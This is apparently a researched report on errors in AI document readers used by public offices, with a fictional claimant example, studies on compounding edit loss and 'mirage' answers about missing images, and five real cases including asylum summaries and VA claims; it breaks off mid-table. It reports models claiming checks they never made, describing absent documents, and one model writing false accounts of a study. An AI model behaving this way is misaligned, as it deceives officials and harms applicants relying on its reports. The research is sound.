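Distractor files are related documents that the task does not require, such as an organisation's expenses policy when the job is to reorganise its accounts. In the main test, the model received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of them with every request. Removing them made little difference at first but raised GPT 5.4's final score by about six points. An office that ran only a short trial could therefore wrongly conclude that irrelevant attachments do no harm.

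All four models tested with tools did worse with them than without, by an average of six points at the end. Being able to run code or open and save files lets a model change one line without retyping the whole document, but the models often rewrote whole files anyway. They also used more input text. The researchers had built only a basic set of tools, so the result does not rule out gains from software designed for a particular kind of document.

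### How small losses compound

If each step damages a fraction q of the content that is still correct, and nothing repairs it later, the share that survives k steps is

(1 − q)^k.

If 1% is lost at each of 20 steps, 0.99^20, or about 82%, remains. In the running example, 20 steps would leave about 36,400 fields wrong, compared with 2,000 after a single reading.

The average loss doesn't show how damage is distributed across files. If each step leaves 98% of files untouched and destroys half of the remaining content in the other 2%, the average loss per step is again 1%, and about 82% of the content survives 20 steps on average. But 0.98^20 is about 67%, so out of 10,000 files, about 6,700 would be intact and the other 3,300 would have lost at least half their content. Laban and colleagues found a pattern closer to this than to steady loss. Drops of 10 points or more in a single round trip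 accounted for at least 80% of the total loss in every model, while in many other rounds the documents came back almost intact.

The formula extrapolates poorly from a short test. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% in the first round trip. Ten round trips at that rate would leave about 56%, but it kept 71.5%. One reason is that most documents in the test had fewer than ten edits, so some edits came up again, and models do less new damage when they repeat an edit. Four models that were made to repeat a single edit throughout had final scores roughly 20 points higher than with varied edits.

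### From 20 edits to a single pass over a claims file

After the paper attracted attention, the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of delegated work with little checking between steps, not a measure of overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. They also caution against concluding that AI has no practical value at work. They put the loss for strong models at 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, which matches the range of the five best models in the paper, and at under 1% for Python. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage through verification and specialised tools, which is plausible, but Microsoft gives no figures for how much these measures help.

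The 25% loss therefore does not measure the error rate of document readers. A document reader that extracts 20 fields from a claim leaves the claim unchanged, so a mistake in one field does not carry over into the next reading. The closest figure in DELEGATE-52 is the loss after two interactions, which was between 3% and 6% for the best three models. Those two interactions each rewrote a whole document, which is probably harder than copying out a few values.

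Other features of a claims file suggest greater losses. Many files are longer than the test documents, which had 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and contain papers irrelevant to the question. They also consist largely of ordinary prose, and in single round trips GPT 5.2 averaged 90% on everyday documents, compared with 97% on scientific and engineering ones. Edits that split or merged documents scored slightly lower than other edits, which matters when a model has to combine several letters into one account. Severe losses can also occur at the start, as 14% of GPT 5.4's runs lost 10 points or more in the first round trip.

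The test provides no direct evidence about summaries, because its method works only for edits that a model can reverse, and nobody can reconstruct a letter from a summary that left half of it out. The results apply more closely when a summary becomes a working document. If software rewrites a case summary each time a letter arrives, using the previous summary instead of the file, every update has to retain the daughter's departure. The same is true of a detail from an asylum interview that passes from one summary to the next. Software that writes each new summary from the original documents can still omit the detail, but an earlier omission does not carry over.

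Newer models have also come out since the test. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%, so current models may well do better on the same edits. The same may not be true of summaries, because in Vectara's results some of the newest models added unsupported claims more often than older ones.

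## Fabricated verification: reporting checks that were not made

An official who sees the line "Dose confirmed against doctor's letter" in Mr Adler's record has little reason to open the letter. If no such check took place, the line does more harm than an ordinary misreading, because it leads the official to skip the step that might have caught a misreading.

The line can be false in four ways, and an office needs a different record to detect each.

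| What happened | In Mr Adler's file | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No document arrived | The upload failed and the model described a letter anyway | A list of the files the model received |
| The document arrived but the model never opened it | The letter was in the folder, but the model read only the form | A log of the pages opened |
| A tool returned part of a result | A search covered the first ten pages and the letter was on page 12 | The pages searched, and how many there were |
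| The check tested something else | The software compared the dose with last year's letter | The passage compared |

A model can report a check it did not make without intending to deceive. Phrases like "confirmed against letter" are common in case files, so a model can produce one as readily as it produces a likely number for a blurred digit.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

In *Mirage*, published in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested what AI models do when no document arrives. They sent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about images, without the images. There were ten questions in each of 20 categories, which ranged from chest X-rays to licence plates and handwritten notes. A typical question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The researchers did not tell the models that the image was missing, and the right response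 was to ask for it.

GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage, the researchers' term for a confident description of an image that the model never received. On average, the models produced mirages for over 60% of the questions. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models, presumably because the instruction implies that there is evidence to look at.

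Consumer chat products detected the missing image more often than the programming interfaces that companies and offices use to build their own systems. But the chat products lost this advantage when the message included a line such as "Number of attachments: 1". Document-processing software could easily add such a line, and it would remain even if the upload failed.

The invented details were specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number on a non-existent licence plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, it returned a reminder to check the expiry date on the milk. The invented note is the closest of these to office work, where staff would file such text as the applicant's own words.

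Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying the images. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common. A failed upload could therefore add a false diagnosis of serious illness to an applicant's record. It could also add a false normal result, as GPT-5 reported a clear chest X-ray when there was no image.

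Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and descriptions of real images. Both name particular features, refer to "the image provided" and express no doubt. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer also mentions features of the missing image. The researchers base this on their own reading of the outputs, not on a blind test, but it is unsurprising because a person who sees only the output has nothing to compare it with. Comparing several outputs helps. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, a contradiction that an office running one model once would not see.

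Test scores do not reveal the problem either. Across six public tests of image understanding, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the researchers removed the images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A trial in which nearly every letter agrees with the form could mislead an office in the same way, because "confirmed" would almost always be correct whether or not the model had read the letter.

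The 60% rate does not show how often document readers describe missing letters. Every question in the test asked directly about an image, which invites a description, and the models date from 2025. Ordinary software can also detect an empty attachment before the model processes it.

Developers run similar tests. PC Gamer reported that a slide on deception in the launch video for GPT-5 included results for "CharXiv missing image". CharXiv is a public set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The slide is a poor source for numbers, since its bar for 47.4% was about three times as high as its bar for 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) was the first to discuss the company's tests for deceptive behaviour. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI repeated these tests and added one named "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", for a behaviour it had found in an earlier model. "Deceptive"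 here describes what the output would lead a reader to believe, so the tests do not need to establish a motive. A developer's test cannot cover a failed upload in an office's own software, but the office can easily test that by submitting a few forms with no letter attached.

### Files that the model had but did not check

It is harder to show that a model had a file and did not open it, because the output may look the same as a misreading. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) documents one likely case. In September 2026, Sánchez was preparing a paper with help from Anthropic's Fable 5. In several responses, the model presented accurate tables from the experiment's result files together with three false or unverified accounts of the study. It misdescribed the purpose of a script, wrongly stated that the paper had no test requiring long chains of look-ups, and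 wrote a hostile review based on a description of the study's panel of models that it had not verified.

Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. The model then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This admission is weak evidence of what the model had opened, because the same model wrote it after being challenged. The source documents are much better evidence that the accounts were wrong.

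One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but this one shows a problem with spot checks. An official who checked a figure in one of the tables would have found it correct and might well have trusted the explanation beside it. The false page numbers in the planted-error test described earlier create the same problem, because a page number looks like proof that somebody consulted the page.

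### Why models answer without looking

One likely cause is that the question often gives away the answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give a mathematical account of this. Training rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the correct answer. The best possible model that ignores the image does worse on this measure than the best possible model that uses it, and the difference is

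H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image).

H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer remains given the information after the bar. If the image adds little to what the question already implies, the difference is small, and training does little to teach the model to use the image.

Suppose that 98% of doctors' letters confirm the dose on the form. A model that never opens a letter and always gives "confirmed" a probability of 98% has an average uncertainty of 0.14 bits per letter. Reading every letter perfectly would remove that uncertainty. If half the letters disagreed with the form, reading them would remove a full bit per letter, about seven times as much. The incentive to look for discrepancies therefore weakens as they become rarer, although the purpose of the check is to find them.

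The formula shows that a model can ignore images and still do almost as well in training, but not that real models do so. There is some evidence that the conditions for this exist. Ahmed and colleagues found that, for 46% of questions across ten kinds of material, at least one of five commercial models could answer correctly without the image, though with five attempts per question some were surely lucky guesses. Simple guessing does not explain everything, however. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three tests than when they left the image out without comment.

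Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of the behaviour inside two openly available models. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave much the same answer with and without the image. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise such answers. Probes that used the difference between two answers about the same image were right 96% to 97% of the time on radiology questions. Basic probes given one answer at a time were right 61% to 72% of the time across three tests, where chance is 50%. An office usually has one answer per letter, so the accuracy it could expect would be closer to the lower figures. The labels are also uncertain, since a model that reads an image properly may reach the same answer it would have guessed without it.

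Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, based on differences between the tests. In some cases the model answers from the wording alone, and in others it forms an internal representation of an image that is not there. They have not tested this hypothesis by intervening in the models.

The evidence is stronger for another cause: training seldom rewards a model for declining to answer. Ordinary training examples pair each question with the right image, so they never show what to do with a blank page. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on different sets of examples. Before retraining, it answered 45% of questions about blank or wrong images as if the image were the right one. Training on valid images alone raised this to 96%. Adding examples of refusing unanswerable questions about valid images lowered it only to 77%, whereas adding blank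 and wrong images, with a refusal as the correct response, lowered it to 6%. Because the researchers changed only the examples, the differences are good evidence of cause and effect, at least in this model.

It is less certain that models report checks they did not make because training rewards them for finishing tasks. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) consider it plausible, but not established, that models tend to produce what the user appears to want. Pressure to answer does seem to matter. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, an instruction to answer directly raised the original Qwen model's rate from 45% to 90%. An office that tells its document reader to fill every field may be applying similar pressure.

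### Training models to decline, and what it costs

Ahmed and colleagues' full method first trains the model to match questions with the right images, then trains it to decline when the image is blank or wrong. They tested it on 1,000 new questions, each shown with four images: the right one, a blank one, an unrelated one, and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. In 15 training runs on ten open models, the share of blank or wrong images that the models answered as if valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

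The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image shown | Response counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered as if valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | Answered as if valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Answered as if valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Refused | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the model also refused valid images. The refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across runs that differed only in their random starting point. In one run on another model, it reached 44% and accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

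Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 applications in the running example have a blank page where the letter should be and the other 9,900 have the right letter. At the rates in the table, training would reduce the invented letters from 74 to fewer than one. It would also raise the number of valid letters refused from about 257 to 1,465, so staff would have to read about 1,200 more. Training would not be worth this extra reading for blank pages alone, because ordinary software can detect most of them. A letter about the wrong patient is much harder for such software to detect, but training helps least with these letters. The model would still accept about 24 out of 100 of them, compared with 38 before.

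Instructions reduced the original model's mirage rate by a similar amount but made it refuse more valid images. When told to abstain if the image did not support the question, the model had a mirage rate of 7% and refused 38% of valid images. When told to first classify whether the image was relevant, it had a rate under 1% but refused 71% of valid images. Before training, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower mirage rate (28%) than the 7-billion-parameter version (45%).

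The true mirage rates are probably lower than these figures, because a model judged the responses and people who reviewed a sample of 420 agreed with only about 60% of its mirage verdicts. The researchers did not train any commercial models, and they built the main test the same way as the training examples. On an outside test built differently, the rate still fell from 38% to 5%.

Another approach compares an unmodified model's answers with and without the image. If the answer stays the same, the image may have had no influence. Asadi and colleagues report that a system built around such comparisons had no mirages on heart scans and kept its diagnostic accuracy, though the individual models inside it still produced them. The method is less informative for a document reader because, if most letters confirm the form, the answers will usually agree even when the model has read the letter.

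### Tools that report partial results as complete

Many document readers use tools, programs the model can call to search a database or open a file. The model sees only the message the tool returns. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, October 2026) described misleading messages in a research assistant for the digitised archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. A search for documents from 1920 returned a message beginning "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772, but the tool fetched at most 20. Another tool returned the message "Searched the FULL text" although it had stopped after a million characters. In one document, a search term first appeared 72 characters beyond that limit.

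A model that repeats such a message passes on a false account of how far the search went, but it has not invented a check, because a search did take place.

Jeffries tested how much the wording mattered by changing only the message shown with each search result. The clear version for 1920 began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" and warned that the list was incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the same questions from both versions, five times per question. The table gives the share of answers with a claim that the evidence contradicted or could not support.

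| What the original message left out | Original message | Clear message |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| The total number of matches | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier came from | 100% | 94% |

Jeffries then tested verifiers, models that receive the tool's message and the answer and check whether the message supports every claim. Jeffries wrote ten false answers for each of the first three faults, and three verifiers checked each answer against both the original message and the clear one. They accepted the false answers all 90 times with the original messages and rejected them all 90 times with the clear messages. In accepting them, the verifiers had followed the prompt, because the original messages did support the false answers.

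In a further test, two verifiers each judged 46 false answers that the models had written themselves. Asking whether an answer was correct, rather than just supported, made no real difference, as the verifiers still accepted it in 90 of 92 judgements. When they were given the missing facts but asked only about support, they accepted the answer in 56 of the 92 judgements. When they were given the facts and asked about correctness, they accepted none. An office that adds a second model to check the first will therefore gain little if both see only the same incomplete message.

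Clearer wording did not fix the confusion between identifiers. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately, and all but two of the 17,807 document numbers were also valid scan numbers for something else. When a model used a document number to request a scan, the system returned a page from an unrelated item instead of an error. Jeffries concludes that software has to enforce the distinction between the two kinds of number. The same fault could be serious in an office where a case number is also a valid patient number, because a check might open another person's record and report a match.

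The experiment shows that wording alone can cause this kind of false report. Its percentages do not measure how common misleading messages are, because Jeffries chose cases that had already gone wrong in one system. The models also had a single message to work from, whereas a deployed system could search again. The clear messages included instructions as well as facts, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Jeffries also found similar misleading messages outside the archive, in two well-known open-source systems, one of which cut lines off at 500 characters without marking the cut.

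### Claim, artefact and verdict

A check can also run as intended and still test the wrong thing. In a November 2026 paper on AI-produced research, Eigner and colleagues distinguish three parts of any check: the claim, which is what the author states; the artefact, which is what the software runs, such as a proof, a script or a comparison; and the verdict, which is the result the tool reports. A reliable tool guarantees only that the verdict is right about the artefact. Someone still has to establish that the artefact represents the claim.

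In Mr Adler's case, the claim is that the dose on his form matches the dose in his current letter. The artefact might be a comparison of two extracted values, with the verdict "match". If the software took the second value from a letter written last year, when he was on 10 units, it would correctly report that 10 equals 10. It would also report a match if the model had misread the dose as 10 in both current documents in the same pass.

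Ambiguous wording can also lead a check to test something other than what the author meant. Eigner and colleagues ran their system on the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system tested both readings, and two of its three tools refuted the first and proved the second. No computation can establish which one the author meant. A similar problem arises with a form question about falls in the past year, because Mr Adler's letter records only that he has had none since he left hospital. The answer "no falls" would pass a check against the letter, even though the letter does not cover the other eleven months or so.

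Agreement between AI systems does not solve this, since two systems that misinterpret the claim in the same way will agree. Eigner and colleagues cite a proof that no program can always decide whether a formal mathematical statement is faithful to the original text. Most office forms are much simpler, and a written rule can specify which letter and which dose to compare, but an official has to choose when the wording allows two readings.

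One of the tests Eigner and colleagues propose is to change one item and run the check again, which would be easy to do in an office. If the office substitutes a letter that gives 12 units and the output is still "Dose confirmed", the check did not depend on the letter. The test would detect both an unopened file and a comparison with the wrong file. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how well their framework works. Their demonstration covered two claims and did not include the audit that this test is part of.

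### The evidence that a real check should leave

Sánchez distinguishes between a citation and a receipt. A citation is a reference that the model supplies, such as "see letter, page 1". A receipt is a reference that another person can check against a stored file. A receipt is useful only if the reviewer can open the file, so a link to a folder they have no permission to see does not count.

The software that runs the check has to write the record, because a model can invent a log entry as easily as it can invent a dose. Eigner and colleagues' system fixes the list of claims before any tool runs. An AI agent then follows a set procedure for each check. It saves the exact instructions, records the start and end times from the system clock, stores the tool's complete output, and computes a hash of the saved file, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters the contents. Failed attempts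 stay on the record. An office would be safer having ordinary software carry out these steps without relying on the model.

For Mr Adler's misread dose, a genuine check might leave this record:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The dose on the form equals the dose in the current doctor's letter |
| File | Doctor's letter dated 6 May, one page, with its hash |
| Page opened | Page 1 of 1 |
| Passages compared | Extracted from the form: "10 units". In the letter: "16 units of insulin every evening" |
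| Time | Started 10:42:07, finished 10:42:09 |
| Result | No match; sent to a reviewer |

From the file and page entries, a reviewer could tell if the letter never arrived or the model never opened it. "Page 1 of 1" also shows that the search was complete, which "page 1" alone would not. The letter's date would show if the model had used last year's dose for the comparison.

Such a log still cannot prove that the model used what it opened, since a model can receive an image and answer from the wording of the question. It also cannot make up for bad data. Jeffries cites a system that checks a model's claims against signed receipts from its tools, and the system's developer concedes that a receipt stays valid when the underlying data are wrong. The most useful entry is therefore the passages compared, particularly if the record includes an image of each passage as well as the model's transcription,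 because a reviewer can then see a mismatch such as 10 and 16. Checkers that trace values to their source can supply these images, and some offices will be legally required to keep logs anyway. If the record for a "confirmed" dose has no passage to look at, the office should treat the dose as unchecked.

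## How wrong readings reached officials: five cases

Mr Adler's file is invented, but real offices have had errors much like those in it. Five cases are fairly well documented, because in each an agency published its own evaluation, a reporter saw the records, or officials talked to the press. They concern asylum interviews, a ship's cargo, a patient's medical record, job applications and disability claims.

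The asylum case is the only one in which the agency has confirmed that its tool uses a language model. A chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo, and nearly all current chatbots use language models. The tool that wrote the patient's record probably uses one too. The VA describes its claims software as machine learning, a broader term for programs that learn from data. The tool that sorted the job applications may have done little more than search for a word. Staff relied on the output of all five tools in much the same way.

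### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide claims. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, identifies the tool's model as GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. If a summary omits a threat that the applicant described, the official might refuse asylum to someone who would be in danger on return.

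The Home Office ran two eight-week pilots in 2024, in which officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. With a summary, they took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The officials recorded these times themselves, and the Home Office had picked their units because they were available rather than typical.

Technical specialists checked each summary before any official saw it. They removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* refers to "serious errors", but the evaluation does not describe the faults, so it is unclear how many could have changed a decision.

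When the Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions, quality was similar with and without the tool, and reviewers linked none of the faults they found to it. This is reassuring about summaries that specialists have already approved, but the pilot did not test what happens when an official receives one of the 9%. The 23 minutes cover only the officials' time, so it is unclear whether the tool saved time once the specialists' work is included.

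Critics and ministers have repeated another figure from the pilot, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Of the 60 officials who had the tool in the first pilot, 26 answered the survey, so the 23% represents six people, not a proportion of the summaries. The Home Office left out the six replies to the second survey. In the first survey, 77% of respondents felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

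The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript to check it, and some officials reported that they saved little time as a result.

The rollout came a year after the Home Office announced it. EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* reported the announcement in April 2025. The following January, Alsherif (2026), in *Saving time, risking lives*, expected the tool to go into use that month. On 20 April 2026 the minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament that it was not yet in operational use, according to Parallel Parliament. In his next answer, published on 28 April, he said it had become operational as of 27 April.

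Norris was answering a question about how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching officials. His answer, recorded by Parallel Parliament, cited the rule that officials must read all the evidence and the regular quality checks on interviews and decisions. He also described expert testing and a feedback inbox for a separate tool that searches country policy. A similar arrangement for the interview summaries was still "being set out" as the summary tool went live. He did not mention specialists checking each summary.

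It is therefore unclear whether the specialists continued their check, but they probably did not. To find an omission, a specialist would have to read the transcript, which would take longer than the 23 minutes the summary saves. If the check has stopped and the error rate has stayed the same, about 9% of the summaries that reach officials are inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office may have improved the tool since 2024, but it gave no newer error rate in either answer.

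The main disagreement is about how much protection the reading rule gives. Alsherif and Deen object that officials do not have to verify the summary against the transcript. They add that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool, so applicants cannot correct their interview summaries. Martha Dark of Foxglove, a campaign group on technology and rights, says in The Star's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025) that a human decision can still rest on a wrong summary. The Home Office reports that none of the officials it interviewed felt the summary had influenced their decisions.

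People are poor judges of what has influenced them, so the interviews are weak evidence. The time saving is more informative. If officials spend a third less time on transcripts when they have a summary, they are presumably reading some parts faster or rereading them less often. That is harmless if the summary only refreshes their memory of a case they know, as some of them described, but riskier if they skim the pages containing what the summary left out. The pilot did not record which pages they read.

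No public evidence so far links a wrong asylum decision to a summary. But a legal opinion that the Open Rights Group published in March 2026 concludes that the tools are probably unlawful.

### A Chinese ship and a false intelligence report

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the US military circulated an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. CNN had four sources, all unnamed, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

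An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of what it carries. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* recounts that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

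Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an AI chatbot had produced its contents and got the cargo wrong, and they called off the interception.

Reformatting the answer hid that it came from a chatbot. People who read an answer in a chat window know its source and may question it. In the standard layout, the answer looked like every other intelligence report, and a commander would reasonably assume that an analyst had weighed the evidence. The line "Dose confirmed against doctor's letter" in Mr Adler's file had much the same effect, but here the layout alone gave the impression of a check, without anyone writing a false statement. If the report had quoted the relevant line of the manifest beside its conclusion, a reader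 could have compared the two.

According to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst used. Without knowing the cargo, outsiders cannot tell what kind of error this was. The chatbot may have misread an entry, invented one, or joined two true facts from different sources, as in the summary that combined last year's insulin dose with this year's discharge date. The tool may have been commercial or the government's own. This may make little difference, since the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to a former senior official who spoke to CNN.

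TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* lists further unknowns, including which checks the report had passed and whether the analyst knew the chatbot had misinterpreted the data. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command commented. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them.

All these articles retell CNN's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. Some also exaggerate it. Engadget reported that the military nearly attacked the ship, but the preparations were for boarding it. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. The basic sequence of events is more credible because four people with knowledge of them described it.

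### A London patient with someone else's illnesses

A healthy man in his mid-twenties who had never had diabetes received a letter inviting him to a yearly eye screening for people with diabetes. Nolan (2025) reviewed his medical records for the Fortune article *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* and found a summary marked as "generated by Annie AI". Annie, a product of Anima Health, suggests medical codes and a summary for each document that arrives at a doctor's practice, and a member of staff is supposed to review them before filing.

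The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time the summary appeared. The summary did not mention tonsillitis. It recorded type 2 diabetes, chest pain, shortness of breath and probable angina from coronary artery disease, and it listed drugs with their doses. According to the patient and his other records, none of this was true. The summary gave the document's source as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

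Annie may have received an empty or unreadable page, since its output resembles the descriptions that models produced when researchers sent them no image. A misreading is unlikely, because a blurred scan might turn a 16 into a 10 but would hardly turn tonsillitis into heart disease and add a fictitious address. The address could also be placeholder text from a sample document that got into the system. Nobody has published the original document, and Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions.

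Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the health service, told Nolan that the member of staff who reviewed the summary had spotted the mistake and started to correct it, but was then distracted and saved the original version by accident. The formula given earlier for remaining errors assumes that an office corrects every error its reviewers find. Here the practice filed an error its reviewer had found, so counting the errors reviewers notice would have overstated how well the review worked.

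Noble called it a one-off human error. Another health service employee replied, in effect, that such slips are bound to happen if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. The second view is more convincing as a guide to prevention, because correcting a wrong summary depends on somebody noticing it and then saving the right file, and some of those attempts will fail. Noble also stated that AI never processes documents at the practice, because Annie only makes suggestions to a reviewer. The practice meant to work that way, but this suggestion entered the record unchanged.

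The man took the letter for an administrative mistake. He happened to have a routine blood test the next day. The nurse there questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes together. Nolan presumes that the false summary led to the screening invitation. That is likely, since the man had no diabetes, but she does not trace how it happened.

An unnecessary eye test would have done him little harm, but a false record of heart disease and medication could do much more if a doctor relied on it in an emergency. The man was well placed to catch the error because he was young, healthy and sure he did not have diabetes. An elderly patient with several illnesses might have accepted one more diagnosis. In August 2026, The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reported a watchdog's warning that errors in AI-written notes may stay in the record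 unless the patient catches them.

### Job applications at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement

In the autumn of 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a mandate to add 10,000 officers by the end of the year, and it used an AI tool to speed up hiring, according to Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training*. Recruits with police experience took a four-week online course, while everyone else had to attend an eight-week course at a federal training centre in Georgia.

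The tool scanned résumés to decide who qualified for the short course. Two unnamed officials told NBC News that it chose everyone whose résumé contained the word "officer". The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*, which summarises their account, notes that these included people who had written only that they hoped to become ICE officers. Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained* gives compliance officers as another example. The tool classified most new applicants as experienced police, and ICE sent some of them to field offices without the full course.

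Neither official described the software. A language model would normally use the surrounding words to tell a compliance officer from a police officer, so the pattern suggests a keyword search, or perhaps a badly written instruction. Either way, a single rule misclassified people across the whole intake. Such errors can affect many people quickly, but they are easy to find. If only a fifth of the people on the short course had been there by mistake, somebody who read 20 of their résumés at random would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one such mistake.

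ICE discovered the problem more than a month into the hiring drive. How it did so is not public. Staff reviewed the résumés by hand, and ICE began recalling the affected recruits for the full course. The officials did not know how many people had received the wrong training or how many had already begun making arrests. They pointed out that field offices give new officers further training before sending them out, and that the affected recruits had probably received it, so some may have been better prepared than the headlines suggest.

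The evidence is weaker than in the other four cases because it comes only from one news organisation's interviews with two officials, who were not authorised to speak. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, had not commented when the articles appeared.

### Disability claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The VA compensates veterans for injuries and illnesses connected with their service. Paul Shute, who used to direct its benefits automation, told The War Horse, a news site about the military, that collecting and interpreting evidence took about 86% of the time a claim was pending. In December 2021, the VA introduced a tool for this work called Automated Decision Support.

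The tool gathers a veteran's medical and service records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. After the tool has sorted out which claims still need a medical examination, a human rater consults the summary when deciding how severe the condition is and how far military service caused it. The tool was handling 50,000 claims a month by April 2026, according to an investigation published by KSL and conducted by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. The VA plans to use it on 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

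The tool could harm a veteran by overlooking a record, so that the summary makes the claim look weaker than it is, or by sending the claim to a rater without an examination the veteran needed. People can make the same mistakes without software. The law requires the VA to help veterans obtain their evidence, and lawyers call a failure to do so a duty-to-assist error.

In 2023 VA OIG examined two samples of 30 summary sheets that an early version of the tool had produced for blood pressure claims. *VA's automated benefits system made errors* (2023) reports that 37% of the first sample and 57% of the second were deficient. The sheets left out some readings and medication, misstated other readings, and did not show when a reading came from an emergency visit, where stress can raise blood pressure. The software had missed information, picked up false evidence and failed to search all the VA's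 record systems.

The VA's own reviewers had scored sheets at 100% that VA OIG found deficient. A contractor later found similar deficiencies in every sheet it examined. One VA leader conceded that the internal reviewers, whose expertise was not in automation, may have been the wrong people for the job.

In 2025 the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals within the VA, found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's treatment records. The VA had denied the veteran's asthma claim without providing an examination, and the judge sent the claim back. In a 2024 case, the VA proposed cutting a veteran's compensation for hearing loss after an automated system failed to find relevant evidence. The veteran supplied more records and received a higher rating. Staff at three regional offices also told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool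 often misses details.

These cases and complaints show that the tool makes errors and that some of them reach decisions, but not how common such errors are. The Beam opens its investigation with Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine who won compensation on review after the VA admitted errors in collecting his evidence. The investigation does not establish that the tool made those errors.

### Four VA figures about different groups of claims

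The public argument is mostly about error totals. The VA recorded about 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021, before the tool's launch, and more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. The VA denies that the tool caused the increase. Its spokesman, Quinn Slaven, attributes it to a rise in appeals, and Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was the highest in two years. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that Representative Tim Kennedy responded with a lower accuracy figure, also from the VA.

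| Figure | What it measures | Claims covered | Value |
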